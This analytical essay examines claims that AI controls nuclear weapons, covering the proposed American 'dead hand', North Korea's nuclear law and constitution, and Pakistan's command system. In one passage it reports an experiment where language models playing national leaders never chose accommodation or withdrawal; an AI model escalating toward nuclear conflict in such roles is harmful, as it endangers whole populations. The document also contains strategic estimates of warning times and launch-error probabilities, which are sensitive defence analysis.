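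A sanctioned state can obtain a language model capable of helping its military staff with analysis, translation and programming. To make the model useful for nuclear planning, the state would also need secret documents in digital form, engineers to keep the system running on an isolated network, and officers who know the subject well enough to notice wrong answers.

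## How to sort a claim that AI controls nuclear weapons

A claim that "AI" controls a state's nuclear weapons could be about relays in a bunker, a radar program, a trained classifier or a language model. Specialists disagree about whether the first two count as AI. Asking five questions in order usually shows which system the claim is about and how much of the launch decision it makes.

### What counts as AI

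SIPRI uses AI as an umbrella term for both rule-based systems and machine learning, so under its definition missile-warning systems have contained AI since the Cold War. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also includes systems that reason from explicit descriptions written by people. Historical usage supports this broad definition. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, point out that both superpowers built their early-warning systems with "what was then accepted as cutting-edge AI".

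Others use "AI" only for systems that do more than follow written instructions. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage in the European Union's AI Act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Act does not apply to military systems, but many people would make the same distinction.

The use of the term "AI" can shift even within one institute. SIPRI's 2024 paper lists missile guidance among the old uses of rule-based AI. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, also published by SIPRI, says the American Minuteman III missile has sophisticated navigation but does not learn or adapt "in the same way as an AI system".

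Using "AI" broadly makes it easier to see that machines have shaped nuclear decisions for more than sixty years, and that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are relevant to today's debate. But it gives the same name to a program whose every rule an engineer can read and a model whose rules nobody can read. It also sets no obvious limit on how simple a system can be and still count as AI, and it lets headline writers present forty-year-old software as news.

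The narrow usage of "AI" highlights what has changed, such as the dependence on training data and the difficulty of testing, but it obscures the danger of simple machines. A government could wire three sensors to a launch circuit, with no crew, and truthfully announce that no AI in this sense controlled its weapons. Neither usage is wrong, so it is safest to describe the mechanism without using the word "AI".

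### Five questions

The first step is to find the primary text, meaning the article, law, contract or test report on which the claim rests. If nobody can produce one, the claim is a rumour. Journalists shorten their sources and often drop words like "may" and "could", so the original wording needs checking. The primary text also shows who wrote it, which matters because a professor's proposal and a ministry's budget request are very different evidence, even if they describe the same machine.

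The next step is to identify which link in the chain the machine would take over: sensing, assessment, decision, transmission or firing. The phrase "AI in nuclear command and control" is too vague to identify the link. Shanahan notes that American doctrine separates nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority, from NC3, which is the means of carrying it out. A machine can therefore be part of NC3, as a radio is, without making any decisions.

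Reiner and Wehsener found public information on about 99 American NC3 systems and, after interviewing specialists, judged 39 per cent of them plausible candidates for deep learning. That share would be about 42 systems on the lowest estimate of the total (107) and about 93 on the highest (240). Their examples include a radio receiver, submarine radio rooms and a satellite service, and no designer they had spoken to reported plans to put deep learning in them. A headline about "AI in 93 nuclear command systems" would mostly be about communications equipment that deep learning might one day improve. Settling this step requires a description of the machine's output, such as a track on a screen, a message, or a signal that fires a missile.

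The next question is whether people wrote the rule or a program learned it. Training data, contracts for labelling images and accuracy scores all suggest a learned model, while a specification with fixed thresholds suggests a written rule. The label "AI-enabled" in a sales brochure is not evidence of either. Many systems combine the two, so each part needs to be checked separately. For example, a trained classifier might estimate the probability that a track is a missile, while a written rule sounds the alarm whenever the estimate passes 95 per cent.

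The fourth question is what a human can still stop. It helps to ask what happens if the human says nothing, since the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify this. A machine that needs consent won't launch without it, but if the human has only a veto, silence lets the launch go ahead, and a broken telephone line can turn a false alarm into a war. Good evidence includes operating procedures, control of the codes, records of drills, how many minutes an officer has, and whether the officer can see anything besides the machine's output. Shanahan would also require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, since leaders can't question an influence they don't know about.

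The last step is to find out whether the system is fielded, planned or imagined. A fielded system leaves traces such as tests, trained crews and maintenance contracts. A planned one appears in budgets, tenders and official requirements. Opinion articles and war games show only that someone has imagined such a system.

Public evidence on this last point is often thin. Saalman surveys only China, India and the United States, and relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports for information about the weapons. In many entries, Saalman writes that a system "may" contain AI or is "thought to". India's Mirage 2000 aircraft, for instance, are on the list partly because France has added AI to its own Mirages. Saalman acknowledges this uncertainty, but writers who cite the survey may leave it out.

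### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described their solution as "Give artificial intelligence control over the launch button". The article itself is more tentative. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that it "may be necessary" to build an AI system that detects an attack, decides on a response and directs the forces. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

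This was the last of four options. The others were to build forces that could better survive a first strike, to strike first if intelligence indicated a coming attack, and to place American missiles close enough to Russia and China to push them into arms talks. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the choice among the options was not their main concern. Lowther (2019) replied to critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* and admitted that the original article's title was meant to provoke.

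The Bulletin was nevertheless right about which steps would be automated. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The machine would then assess what was happening, select one of the approved responses and send the order. It would take over everything between the sensors and the missile crews, including deciding whether an attack had begun.

"Dead hand" is a misleading name for such a system. Perimeter was meant to act only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The American proposal reduces to

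launch order = P AND W

where P means that the president has approved a response in advance, and W means that the machine has concluded that a matching attack is on its way. The president does not have to be dead or out of contact, and no warhead has to have landed. This is automated launch on warning. A false alarm like that of November 1979 could satisfy W while the president was within reach of a telephone. Lowther and McGiffin themselves wrote that their system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch".

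The rules would be partly written and partly learned. People would write the list of responses, but assessing the attack would probably require a trained model. Lowther and McGiffin did not settle this. They cited AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, but conceded that a system could not practice nuclear war in this way. A narrow system that chose among planned options therefore seemed more feasible to them than a general one that learned. They also conceded that AI might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree", which is a weak case for taking such a risk.

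The president's part comes before the attack, and the article describes no point afterwards at which a human could stop the machine. Lowther later wrote that AI would need the same layers of safeguards that protect against human error, but he did not specify them. If one of those layers were a person who had to agree, the system would save much less time.

The system is still hypothetical. Lowther expected a decision only after several technologies had matured, and he and McGiffin renewed their call for it in 2024. The United States has not adopted their proposal. Saalman found in early 2026 that the government had not explicitly overturned its 2022 commitment to keep a human "in the loop", but had not issued a new nuclear review confirming that commitment either.

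### What the critics said

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the premise that warning time is collapsing. He argued that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives a president more time, although its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear torpedo could not reach Strategic Command, which is far inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington are a real problem, but the United States has lived with them for decades.

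O'Brien's second objection was that software would lack reliable data in a crisis. A Go program always has the position of every piece, but an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and then start destroying them. AI has improved enormously since 2019, and his doubt that software could handle ambiguous data now looks dated. His objection about lost data is still just as strong, because no model can assess an attack through sensors and cables that no longer work.

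O'Brien did want AI used earlier in the process, to analyze intelligence. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the pictures only in January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that matched them in time could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, that warheads were probably already there. O'Brien thought AI should help people decide but never decide for them. To protect the ability to retaliate, he preferred mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air, or British-style letters of last resort.

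Reiner and Wehsener thought the proposal too vague to judge. They wanted to know which subsystems would use deep learning, what new weaknesses this would create, and how errors would add up when one model's output became another's input. Lowther replied to critics in general that they expected perfection from machines while accepting serious flaws in people. His point about accuracy is fair, but it doesn't help much with W, where a single error could start a nuclear war before anyone had time to notice the mistake.

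### From nine states to a war game

The second example is harder to sort because it contains several claims about different machines. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a 2026 article by Nazir and Imtiaz published by the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon institution, describes systems "being built and deployed today across all nine nuclear-armed states" as faster and more opaque than the Soviet warning console of 1983. It then turns directly to an experiment in which three language models played national leaders.

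The primary texts support a much weaker claim. SIPRI found that all nine nuclear-armed states had shown interest in advanced AI for their militaries, which falls far short of deploying it in nuclear systems. It also reported that researchers at Russia's defence ministry saw the opacity and unreliability of current models as a major constraint on using them in the country's missile forces. Nazir and Imtiaz never discuss Britain or France, and they acknowledge that outsiders know almost nothing about how North Korea makes decisions.

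They also misread Saalman's survey. They credit China with AI in warship management and in evaluating threat patterns, but Saalman lists both under India, as they do themselves later in the article. The warship system controls propulsion, electrical power and damage control, and would not launch anything.

| Example in the article | Link in the launch chain | Written or learned? | What can a human stop? | Status |
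|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Sensing and assessment | Written | An officer could reject the alarm | Fielded |
| Indian warship management | None | Unclear | Unclear | Reportedly in development |
| Indian targeting system, 2025 | None; conventional strikes | Probably learned | Unclear | Used, according to an Indian officer |
| Fake audio of a Pakistani nuclear alert, 2025 | Could mislead those assessing a threat | Learned | Officials can check before acting | Circulated during the conflict |
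| Language models as leaders | Decision, inside a game | Learned | Nothing to stop; no weapons involved | Experiment |

No row describes a learned system with authority over real nuclear weapons. In the argument, that fear comes from combining the first row with the last. Payne, who ran the experiment, writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". He found that no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, but that the models did sometimes reduce the level of violence. The article instead reports that no model ever chose to de-escalate under acute pressure.

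The targeting system shows how a real figure can mislead. An Indian officer claimed 94 per cent accuracy, from which Nazir and Imtiaz conclude that one strike in seventeen is potentially wrong. But the share of wrong strikes also depends on how many of the objects examined are real targets. Suppose the system examines 1,000 objects and correctly classifies 94 per cent of the real targets and 94 per cent of the other objects. If half the objects are real targets, it flags 470 of them and 30 other objects, so about one flag in seventeen is wrong. If only 50 are real targets, it flags 47 of them and 57 other objects, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The accuracy figure alone is therefore a poor guide to how many strikes would be wrong, particularly when people check the flags before anyone fires.

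Parts of the article hold up well. The fake audio is a real case of generated material circulating in a crisis between nuclear states. Nazir and Imtiaz are also right that an officer who knows how a satellite can fail is better placed to overrule it than one who receives an unexplained probability. They endorse a "default-to-delay" design, in which unusual inputs slow the system down instead of speeding up the alert. That would be useful in both rule-based and learned systems.

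### Two ways to go wrong

When Nazir and Imtiaz move from a warning console to a war game, they make the common mistake of crediting old automation with the abilities and failings of language models. A commentary in War on the Rocks accurately describes Perimeter as a system that passed launch authority to a lower-level official, but discusses it under the heading of AI, so a reader might make the same mistake and picture a machine that weighed evidence and chose war. Perimeter's circuits could check a few conditions, but they could not bluff, misread a report, respond to a deadline or notice that something about the situation was odd.

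Confusing rule-based automation with frontier AI leads to the wrong precautions. Asking a language model the same question five times can expose unstable advice, but repeating a test on a relay won't expose an error, because the relay will produce the same wrong output each time. An extra rule stopped the Thule radar from mistaking the moon for missiles, but no list of rules could cover everything a language model might write.

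The opposite mistake is to assume that simple, old or human-run systems are safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would never hand launch decisions to AI, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing than democratic ones to give up such power. But a ruler who would never trust AI with a launch decision might still trust a simpler automatic system or a loyal general. Soviet leaders declined a fully automatic system but approved one that let a few officers in a bunker launch all the remaining nuclear weapons.

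Accidents can also happen without modern AI, as the faulty chip of June 1980 and the mistaken Soviet preliminary command showed. The letters of last resort that O'Brien prefers are themselves a kind of dead hand, and a state that copied them without submarines that can hide and wait would lack the letters' main safeguard.

### Does the distinction matter?

One could object that sorting these claims misses the point, because handing a nuclear decision to any machine is dangerous. O'Brien quotes the argument in a 1970s IBM training document that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. This argument applies to a relay as much as to a language model.

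The objection is right about the final steps before a launch. If no person can stop the launch, the people targeted have no reason to care whether the rule behind it was written or learned. A ban could require that a human be able to stop the launch, without mentioning any technology.

The objection is much weaker for sensing, which people cannot do without machines. It also does not cover cases in which nobody delegates anything. After a chatbot's error produced the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026, for example, people made every decision. Shanahan counts automated launch authority among the most serious dangers, but thinks governments could forbid it more easily than they could control hidden influences on advice.

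The distinction also helps in judging whether a claim about a particular state is plausible. Any nuclear state could build a launch circuit, but a state with few sensors would struggle to train a reliable attack classifier.

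## What North Korea could field

Most claims that North Korea has automated its nuclear weapons rest on one sentence in a law that the Supreme People's Assembly, the country's parliament, adopted on 8 September 2022. Article 3 places the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of Kim Jong Un, as head of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body. It also creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him decide on using nuclear weapons and carry out that decision. Under the next clause, if hostile forces endanger the command and control system, the country must respond "automatically and immediately" with a nuclear strike that follows a plan drawn up beforehand. The targets include the enemy's command and the place where the attack began.

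### Machine, standing order or warning

"Automatically" can mean that a machine does something, or that something follows as a matter of course, as when a footballer who is sent off is automatically banned from the next match. The Korean word has the same two senses.

Lee Sangkyu, an analyst at a South Korean defence research institute, prefers the first. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, he compares the clause to Perimeter and thinks reading any delegation of authority into the clause would be excessive. But he expects North Korea to try to build such a system "in the long term" and does not claim that one exists now. He also says Perimeter launches its command rockets by itself, although the best evidence is that the Soviet Union kept a crew in the last step.

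The second reading is a standing order to officers. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, which builds on a US National Defense University study completed a month before the law, suggests that Kim would prepare or record an order in advance, and that officers would then launch whatever weapons were available from set sites at set targets. The command organisation that assists Kim throughout points to humans in the loop, though the law does not specify how this assistance fits with a fixed plan. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, Ankit Panda, an American specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, suggested a variant in which a senior official would have authority to order the strike if Kim were killed.

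The clause is also a warning, whichever of these is right. South Korea has openly declared a plan to strike the North's leadership in a war, and Lee thinks the clause is meant to deter such a strike.

The wording of the trigger suits a threat, or a standing order to officers who will use their judgement, much better than it suits an automatic system. Perimeter required activation by the leaders, nuclear detonations, lost communication links and action by a crew. The North Korean clause requires only that an attack has put the command system in danger, which could be true even if Kim is alive, no nuclear weapon has exploded and the telephones still work. A sensor can register an explosion or a dead line, but somebody has to judge whether a command system is "in danger". One bomb near a bunker might count, and so might heavy jamming. To automate the decision, an engineer would need to replace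 the phrase with measurable conditions, and North Korea has published none.

### The headlines of May 2026

The assembly revised the constitution at a two-day session in March 2026. The German broadcaster DW reported at the time that the changes were not yet clear. South Korea's unification ministry released a text on 5 May. Two days later the country's spy agency, the National Intelligence Service (NIS), briefed a parliamentary committee in a closed meeting, and dramatic headlines followed.

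The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026) reported that a constitutional change now required the military to retaliate if a foreign adversary assassinated Kim. Its evidence was a quotation from the "revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law", which is a separate document from the constitution, and the quoted words match the 2022 clause. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* and Fox News's *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) also put the automatic strike in the constitution. Fox credited the story to the British newspaper The Telegraph, but had already reported the same clause in September 2022 in *North Korea threatens nuclear action if Kim Jong Un assassinated* (Aitken).

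Article 89 is the nuclear passage in North Korea's new constitution. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) prints it beside the 2023 version. The old text gave Kim command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons separately. The new one explicitly gives him command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. It does not provide for an automatic strike or require retaliation. In its commentary, the institute writes that Kim "should" delegate, but its translation has "may", which makes delegation Kim's choice.

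North Korea published the full text of its revised constitution on its web portal, Naenara, on 10 November 2026, according to Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026). In *North Korea drops new constitution*, Cole (2026) reported for Newsweek that a South Korean newspaper had found the text matched the version Seoul had obtained. Cole lists four major changes, including Kim's greater authority over nuclear forces, but a provision for an automatic strike is not among them.

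The intelligence briefing is harder to check because the public knows it only through lawmakers who attended. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (2026), the agency mainly found that the North's wording had become less hostile. The Asia Business Daily's *NIS* adds that the constitution strengthened one-man rule and gave Kim the authority to use nuclear weapons. Neither account mentions automatic retaliation.

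A third account suggests how the confusion arose. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* relays a South Korean newspaper's report on the intelligence material. The article's body correctly attributes delegation to the constitution and the automatic strike to the nuclear law, but the headline attributes the strike to the constitution, so anyone who read only the headline would have come away with the claim that spread.

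| Document | Date | Who commands | Automatic strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear law of 2013 | April 2013 | Kim, as supreme commander of the army | No |
| Law on nuclear forces, Article 3 | September 2022 | Kim, assisted by a command organisation | Yes, if an attack endangers command and control |
| Constitution of 2023, Article 103 | 2023 | Kim, over all armed forces | No |
| Revised constitution, Article 89 | Passed March 2026; released by Seoul in May and Pyongyang in November | Kim, who may delegate nuclear use | No |
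| NIS briefing | 7 May 2026 | Kim, according to lawmakers | Absent from the lawmakers' reported remarks |

The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* confirms that the automatic clause dates from 2022. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, called the killing of Iran's supreme leader a "wake-up call" for Pyongyang. The killing cannot explain the automatic clause, which was written more than three years earlier, but it might explain the new wording on delegation, which the assembly approved about three weeks afterwards. The only public evidence for that link is the timing.

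Specialists also disagree about whether delegation is new. The Institute for the Study of War considers it a new model of command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that nothing has changed, because the 2022 law already provided for devolved authority. But 38 North's 2022 analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The institute is right that delegation is new to the text of the law, but the *Quick Take* may be right that it already existed in practice, since any plan to retaliate after Kim's death needs somebody to carry it out.

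### Kim's control and the problem of passing it on

Narang and Panda (2017), in *Command and Control in North Korea*, argued that Kim's choice between keeping and sharing launch authority would differ in peace and in war. In peacetime he would have sole control, and the warheads might not be assembled, so nobody could launch without many others' help. In a crisis, units would assemble the weapons and move them out, and little might then physically stop a commander from firing. Narang and Panda inferred that the wartime system would "fail deadly", meaning that a breakdown in communications would tend to lead to a launch.

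This was an inference from Kim's incentives, not from any North Korean document. A reply in War on the Rocks the following month warned that there have been at most 13 new nuclear powers in history, so analysts have to rely on analogies, and their choice of analogy drives the conclusion. Comparison with Pakistan suggests that officers in the field would gain authority over time, while comparison with the Soviet Union suggests a bunker and command rockets. Narang and Panda also expected North Korea not to publish its doctrine, because doubt about what would follow Kim's death deters attack. Contrary to their prediction, North Korea published its doctrine in a 2022 law, but the law left most of that doubt in place.

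The National Defense University study set out five ways to pass on authority:

| Model | What happens if Kim cannot act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Officers carry out an order he prepared earlier | Inflexible, and the order may not get through |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may hold back to survive, or become a rival |
| Delegation | Commanders choose how to carry out a launch he has already ordered | He may die before ordering it |
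| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch under stated conditions | They may misread the situation |
| Hybrid | Selected units with short-range weapons have advance authority; Kim keeps the long-range ones | Some units can still launch by mistake |

38 North placed the 2022 law closest to the automatic model, which suits a ruler who distrusts his generals. Kim has replaced senior officers much more often than his father or grandfather did. But the model works only for a single massive retaliation. The law also allows limited strikes, after which somebody must decide what to do next. Article 89 of the constitution lets Kim move towards devolution or pre-delegation, since the body that receives authority could decide whether to use nuclear weapons at all. DW quoted the view that the constitution enshrines Kim's "exclusive right" to use them. Both can be true if Kim can choose when to share that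 right and when to take it back.

North Korea has rehearsed parts of this chain. State media reported drills in March 2023 that simulated a nuclear counterattack, and later that month named a command system, Haekbangasoe ("nuclear trigger"). In April 2024 they reported the system's first use in an exercise, in which rocket units received an alert named Hwasan ("volcano"), switched to a nuclear posture and then fired. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, sees such exercises as evidence of advanced proficiency in command and in authenticating orders. That probably overstates North Korea's proficiency, because the accounts come from state media and Kim himself oversaw the drills. Drills he attends show that his orders can reach the units, but reveal little about what his officers would do without him.

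### A dead hand

The electronics would be the easy part for North Korea. Seismometers, pressure gauges and radiation monitors are ordinary instruments, and the country is small enough to cover with a few dozen of each. But a copy of Perimeter would miss the attack Kim has most reason to fear, a conventional strike on his headquarters, unless it treated lost contact alone as grounds to act. That would risk a mistaken launch.

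North Korea has moved its missiles onto mobile launchers, which are harder to destroy than fixed sites but also harder to reach with an order. The Institute for the Study of War points out that units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with headquarters and so take no part in the retaliation. Buried cables work well only for fixed sites, and American and South Korean forces would try to jam radio links to the mobile launchers. The Soviet Union's solution was a rocket that broadcast the order from above. North Korea builds rockets that could carry a transmitter, but it has never announced testing one for this purpose, and no paired launch like the Soviet exercise of 1984 is publicly known.

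Kim could avoid the need for a surviving link by telling crews in advance to fire if they lose contact during a crisis. This needs no new equipment, and it is dangerous because every crew becomes a separate source of error. Suppose there are 20 crews and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a communications failure for Kim's death. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one crew fires is

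1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 per cent

Jamming would affect many crews at once, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. That makes a false launch more likely to involve several missiles.

A single protected command post, which the organisation in Article 89 could staff, would reduce the number of people who could make this mistake, but it would also give the enemy another target. The growing arsenal makes the choice harder because every additional launcher needs a crew and a way to receive orders. Han puts the stockpile at 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with capacity for about 7 to 18 more each year.

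The problem is worse at sea. Narang and Panda saw no evidence in 2017 that North Korea had built the transmitters needed to reach submerged submarines reliably. North Korea launched a larger missile submarine in 2023, but a submarine that stays near port because it is easy to track cannot wait safely for long, as Britain's letters of last resort require.

North Korea could therefore easily field some kind of dead hand, provided that officers carry out the launch order. Replacing the officers with a circuit would remove the risk that they disobey, but North Korea would still need a way to get the order to the launchers.

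### How much warning Pyongyang would have

Lee calls North Korea's early-warning system "weak". Much of its air-defence network uses Soviet-designed radars built to find aircraft. The country has no known infrared warning satellites. It put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023, but such a satellite photographs a given place only when it passes overhead, so it could miss an attack entirely. A later launch, in May 2024, failed.

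The short distances would leave little time even with good equipment. Suppose South Korea fires a ballistic missile at Pyongyang from 300 km away. Ignoring air resistance, a missile on the most efficient path, launched at 45 degrees, needs a speed of

√(300,000 m × 9.81 m/s²) ≈ 1,700 m/s

and its flight takes

√2 × 1,700 ÷ 9.81 ≈ 245 seconds

The real missile needs about half a minute more, because it has to build up speed. A radar in Pyongyang can't detect it for about the first half minute, because the missile must climb to roughly 7 km to clear the radar's horizon. These two effects roughly cancel, leaving about four minutes of warning. If the crew takes a minute to confirm the track and another to reach Kim, he has two minutes to decide and get an order out. Missiles that need fuelling before launch could not be fired in that time. North Korea's newer solid-fuel missiles might be, if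 their warheads were already attached and their crews were waiting.

A cruise missile is slower but can stay hidden from radar by flying low. At a height of 50 m and a speed of 250 m/s, it would come over the horizon of a ground-level radar in Pyongyang only about 100 seconds before arriving. A radar on the Yellow Sea coast, about 50 km away, would detect it 25 km out to sea. It would then have 75 km left to fly, which gives five minutes of warning, less the time needed to pass on the report. Hills and ground clutter would shorten both warning times.

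Stealth aircraft may be above the horizon and still reflect too little energy for radar to detect. Suppose a radar can detect an ordinary fighter at 300 km, and a stealth aircraft reflects one ten-thousandth as much energy. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the energy reflected, so it shrinks to a tenth, or 30 km. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft covers that distance in two minutes. If it releases a glide bomb 20 km from the target, the radar crew would have 40 seconds between detection and release.

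An airborne radar could help greatly against cruise missiles. In March 2025, state media published photographs of Kim inspecting a large airborne-warning aircraft, apparently based on a Russian-designed Il-76 transport. At 9 km over Pyongyang, it would have a line of sight to a missile flying at 50 m from about 360 km away, which would give up to 24 minutes of warning. That range is the geometric limit, and nobody outside North Korea knows how well the radar detects small objects against the ground. One aircraft also cannot fly around the clock, and an attacker would probably try to shoot it down first.

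Russia is the most likely source of better equipment. Han describes its strategic partnership treaty with North Korea as a military alliance in practice. South Korean officials said in November 2024 that Russia had supplied air-defence equipment for Pyongyang, and monitors from a group of 11 governments reported in 2025 that Russia had sent short-range air-defence systems. These are useful for shooting at aircraft but are not a missile-warning network. Russia could also pass on warnings from its own satellites and radars, though there is no public evidence that it does. Passing on each warning would use up some of the four minutes, and Kim would have to trust a foreign government's information when making his most closely guarded decision, whether to use nuclear weapons.

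North Korea would have so little warning that launching before impact is a poor plan. It has stronger reasons to prepare to retaliate after an attack, or to strike first if an attack seems imminent, which the 2022 law also permits. A new radar in the right place would save minutes, far more than the seconds of processing time that faster software would save.

### Machine learning and language models

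At the ruling party's congress in 2026, Kim directed the development of AI for national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and the new constitution obliges the state to develop defence science and technology. In March 2025, state media reported that he had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones and called unmanned systems and AI a top priority. North Korean researchers have also published work on machine learning for war games and nuclear-reactor safety. This evidence shows interest and some skill, but none of it describes AI in nuclear command.

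North Korea's most realistic use of decision support would be to search images for aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries. It could get commercial satellite images through intermediaries, and its engineers could build on published image-recognition models. Before a crisis, when people have time to check the results, planners could use them to help choose targets.

A classifier for incoming attacks is much less realistic, because North Korea has few recordings to train it on. Its missile tests provide examples only of its own missiles, seen from the launching side. If its radars recorded ten South Korean or American launches a year and engineers saved all of them for testing, they would have 100 examples after ten years. A model that recognised all 100 might still miss 3 per cent of real launches, since a model with that failure rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.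 Russia could offer more data, but recordings from its sensors might not resemble those from North Korea's.

A language model is easier to obtain. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that a North Korean hacking group had been using OpenAI's models to research targets and write phishing messages. For secret work, the military could instead download a large open-weight model and run it on three servers. United Nations sanctions have banned sales of electrical machinery to North Korea since 2017, so it would need smugglers or a front company to get the servers. It could probably afford them, as the FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025.

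Electricity is not a serious obstacle either. Three such servers draw about 30 kilowatts, or 0.26 gigawatt-hours a year. South Korean estimates put the North's annual generation at roughly 25,000 gigawatt-hours, about 100,000 times as much. Blackouts are frequent, but a diesel generator could keep the servers running through them. Training a frontier model would take far more chips and power.

A downloaded model could do ordinary staff work, such as translating intercepted messages, but it could also produce bad advice that sounds confident, for officers who have good reason not to contradict their leader.

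### Verdict for each technology

| Technology | What North Korea could field | How certain | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead hand carried out by officers | Could field one now, using orders prepared in advance | High that it could; low on whether it has, or what the orders contain | Drills in which crews act after losing contact with Kim |
| Fully automatic dead hand | Could build the circuit; a reliable link to scattered launchers is doubtful | Moderate | A rocket that broadcasts in flight while another missile launches elsewhere |
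| Missile warning | A few minutes' notice of some attacks, without infrared satellites to confirm it | High on satellites; moderate on radars | A Russian data link, large new radars or a fleet of airborne-warning aircraft |
| Machine-learning decision support | Image searches and routine sorting; not a dependable attack classifier | Moderate, because little is public about its military programmes | Evidence of large sensor archives or Russian training data |
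| Frontier language model | Could run a capable open-weight model for staff work, but not train a frontier model | High; no evidence of use in nuclear command | Large purchases of chips, or documents linking a model to nuclear planning |

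## What Pakistan could field, with India and Israel for comparison

Kim Jong Un cannot be sure that his generals would obey his orders after his death, which is one of the main reasons to replace officers with a machine. That reason doesn't apply in Pakistan, where the generals largely run the nuclear arsenal themselves. But Pakistan also faces a stronger enemy in neighboring India, whose missiles could arrive within minutes.

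### Who commands Pakistan's weapons

Pakistan's National Command Authority (NCA), a council of ministers and military chiefs chaired by the prime minister, sets nuclear policy and decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), plans operations, guards the warheads, controls the movements of nuclear units and would pass on an order to fire. *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan, 2019) is the most detailed public account of this system. Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who once ran the SPD's arms control directorate, writes that the military has effectively controlled the nuclear programme since 1977.

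Recent reforms have concentrated that control in the army. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs, who had overseen the SPD, and made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of all the armed forces as well. In July 2026, General Aamer Raza became the first commander of a new National Strategic Command, which brings the nuclear units of the army, navy and air force under one headquarters. A month later, the National Assembly replaced references to the old chairman in the NCA's founding law with the army chief's new title, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026). Khan reports that the founding law lets the prime minister delegate some or all of the NCA's powers to the chairman or the head of the SPD. If the change covers that clause, the prime minister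 can now delegate those powers to the army chief.

Two retired Indian generals, writing in The Quint (2026), expect the reforms to bypass the civilian-led NCA. They served in a rival army, and Pakistani officials say that the prime minister still chairs the NCA and that it alone can authorise nuclear use. But if Khan is right, civilian control was weak long before the reforms.

### The "fully automated" system of 2012

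In May 2012, after testing the Ra'ad cruise missile, Pakistan's military announced that it had used the National Command Authority's "fully automated Strategic Command and Control Support System". A reader who saw this phrase out of context could easily think that a computer controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

The rest of the statement, as The Express Tribune reported it at the time, describes a more ordinary system that kept decision-makers informed about their strategic forces around the clock over a digital network. Khan adds that it could follow a missile's flight path in real time. But Pakistan was tracking its own missile on a planned test, so this does not show that the system could track an Indian attack.

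"Fully automated" therefore seems to describe how information reaches the National Command Center, where staff combine the land, sea and air pictures into one display. This work belongs to the assessment and communication stages of the launch chain. The statement does not specify whether any of the software learned from data, and it gives the system no authority to launch.

### Storage, codes and short-range weapons

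Pakistan has historically kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Samar Mubarakmand, a former head of the country's missile development complex, said in 2013 that each weapon was stored in three or four parts, each at a different location, and assembled only at "the eleventh hour". Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) quote this account in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, but warn that they are less confident in their information about Pakistan than about most other nuclear states.

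Khan thinks the warheads probably have locks whose codes the SPD would release only after the NCA had authorised the warheads' use. He also thinks two or three people must act together. He doubts that the locks match those of the Cold War superpowers.

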